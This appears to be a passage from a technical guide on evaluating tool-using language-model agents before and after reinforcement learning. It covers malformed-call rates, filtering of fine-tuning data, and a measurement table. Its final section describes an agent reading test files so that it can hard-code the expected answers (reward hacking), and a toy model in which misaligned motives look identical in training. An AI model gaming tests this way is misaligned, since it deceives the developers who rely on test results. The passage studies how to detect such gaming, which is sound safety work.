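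The choice of task may explain some of the disagreement. Wu et al. (2026, *Mirage or Method?*) examined several surprising claims about reinforcement learning and found that many hold only when the model is already well suited to the task. On harder tasks, the unusual methods behind these claims taught the model little, but standard reinforcement learning still worked. Researchers who study tasks a model can nearly do already are therefore more likely to conclude that training only brings out abilities the model already had.

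### What to measure before and after training

A developer can use the supervised checkpoint to rule out bad candidates and predict which behaviours will become more common, but has to measure most of the agent's behaviour again after reinforcement learning.

| Property | At the supervised checkpoint | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the software handles a malformed call | Test once, since training doesn't change the software | No need to repeat unless the harness changes |
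| Malformed and hallucinated calls | Count them in every format, at the sampling temperature used in training | Count again, including in formats that training didn't use |
| Argument content | Check whether calls run and do what the task requires | Check again, especially for risky paths and flags |
| Tool initiation and number of calls | Compare the rewards of rollouts with and without tools to forecast the direction | Measure again |
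| Potential for improvement | Compare checkpoints by pass@k and held-out loss | Measure the final success rate |
| Habits outside the training tasks | Record how common they are | Measure again on ordinary conversations and unrelated tasks |

Syntax is the behaviour that least needs measuring again after reinforcement learning, provided the supervised checkpoint already produces valid calls reliably in the format and under the sampling settings that the agent will use. But a parser can check syntax automatically, so there is little reason to skip the second measurement. If a test of 3,000 calls finds no malformed ones, the true rate of malformed calls is probably below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, up to 5% of fifty-call tasks would still contain a malformed call.

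One measurement at the end of training may not be enough. In the longer *PRIOR* run, a developer who had checked the filtered model only after 16 updates would have concluded that it had stopped using its tools. Regular checks during training also let developers return to a version from before a collapse.

Inspecting the SFT data cannot replace testing the checkpoint. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it analyzes in Gemini include negative emotion and confusion about the date. A developer who filtered the data but didn't test the checkpoint could wrongly assume that the trait was gone.

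A method can accurately predict how training changes a model's scores without predicting the trait those scores are supposed to measure. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* used only the training data to predict how DPO would change a model's values, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. But most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, so the method probably predicted refusals rather than values in general.

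### Valid calls say little about intent

A parser can check the form of a call, but not why the agent made it. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug and writes:

```
{"name": "run_shell", "arguments": {"command": "cat tests/test_login.py"}}
```

An agent that reads the tests may be trying to understand what the program should do, or it may be looking for the exact inputs so that it can write code that returns the expected answers for only those inputs. The call is the same in both cases, token for token. If the code passes the tests in both cases, an outcome reward is also the same.

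Geodesic illustrates this with another toy model, in which a learner can complete a task from either an aligned or a misaligned motive. Both motives succeed equally often in training but lead to different actions elsewhere. Three runs started with different mixtures of the two motives. Their success rates during training were indistinguishable, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside the training task.

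So if an agent's calls are as well formed after reinforcement learning as before, that is no evidence that its aims have stayed the same. To learn about its aims, a developer has to create situations in which different aims lead to different actions. For the bug fix, the developer could run the finished program on inputs that don't appear in any test the agent could read.
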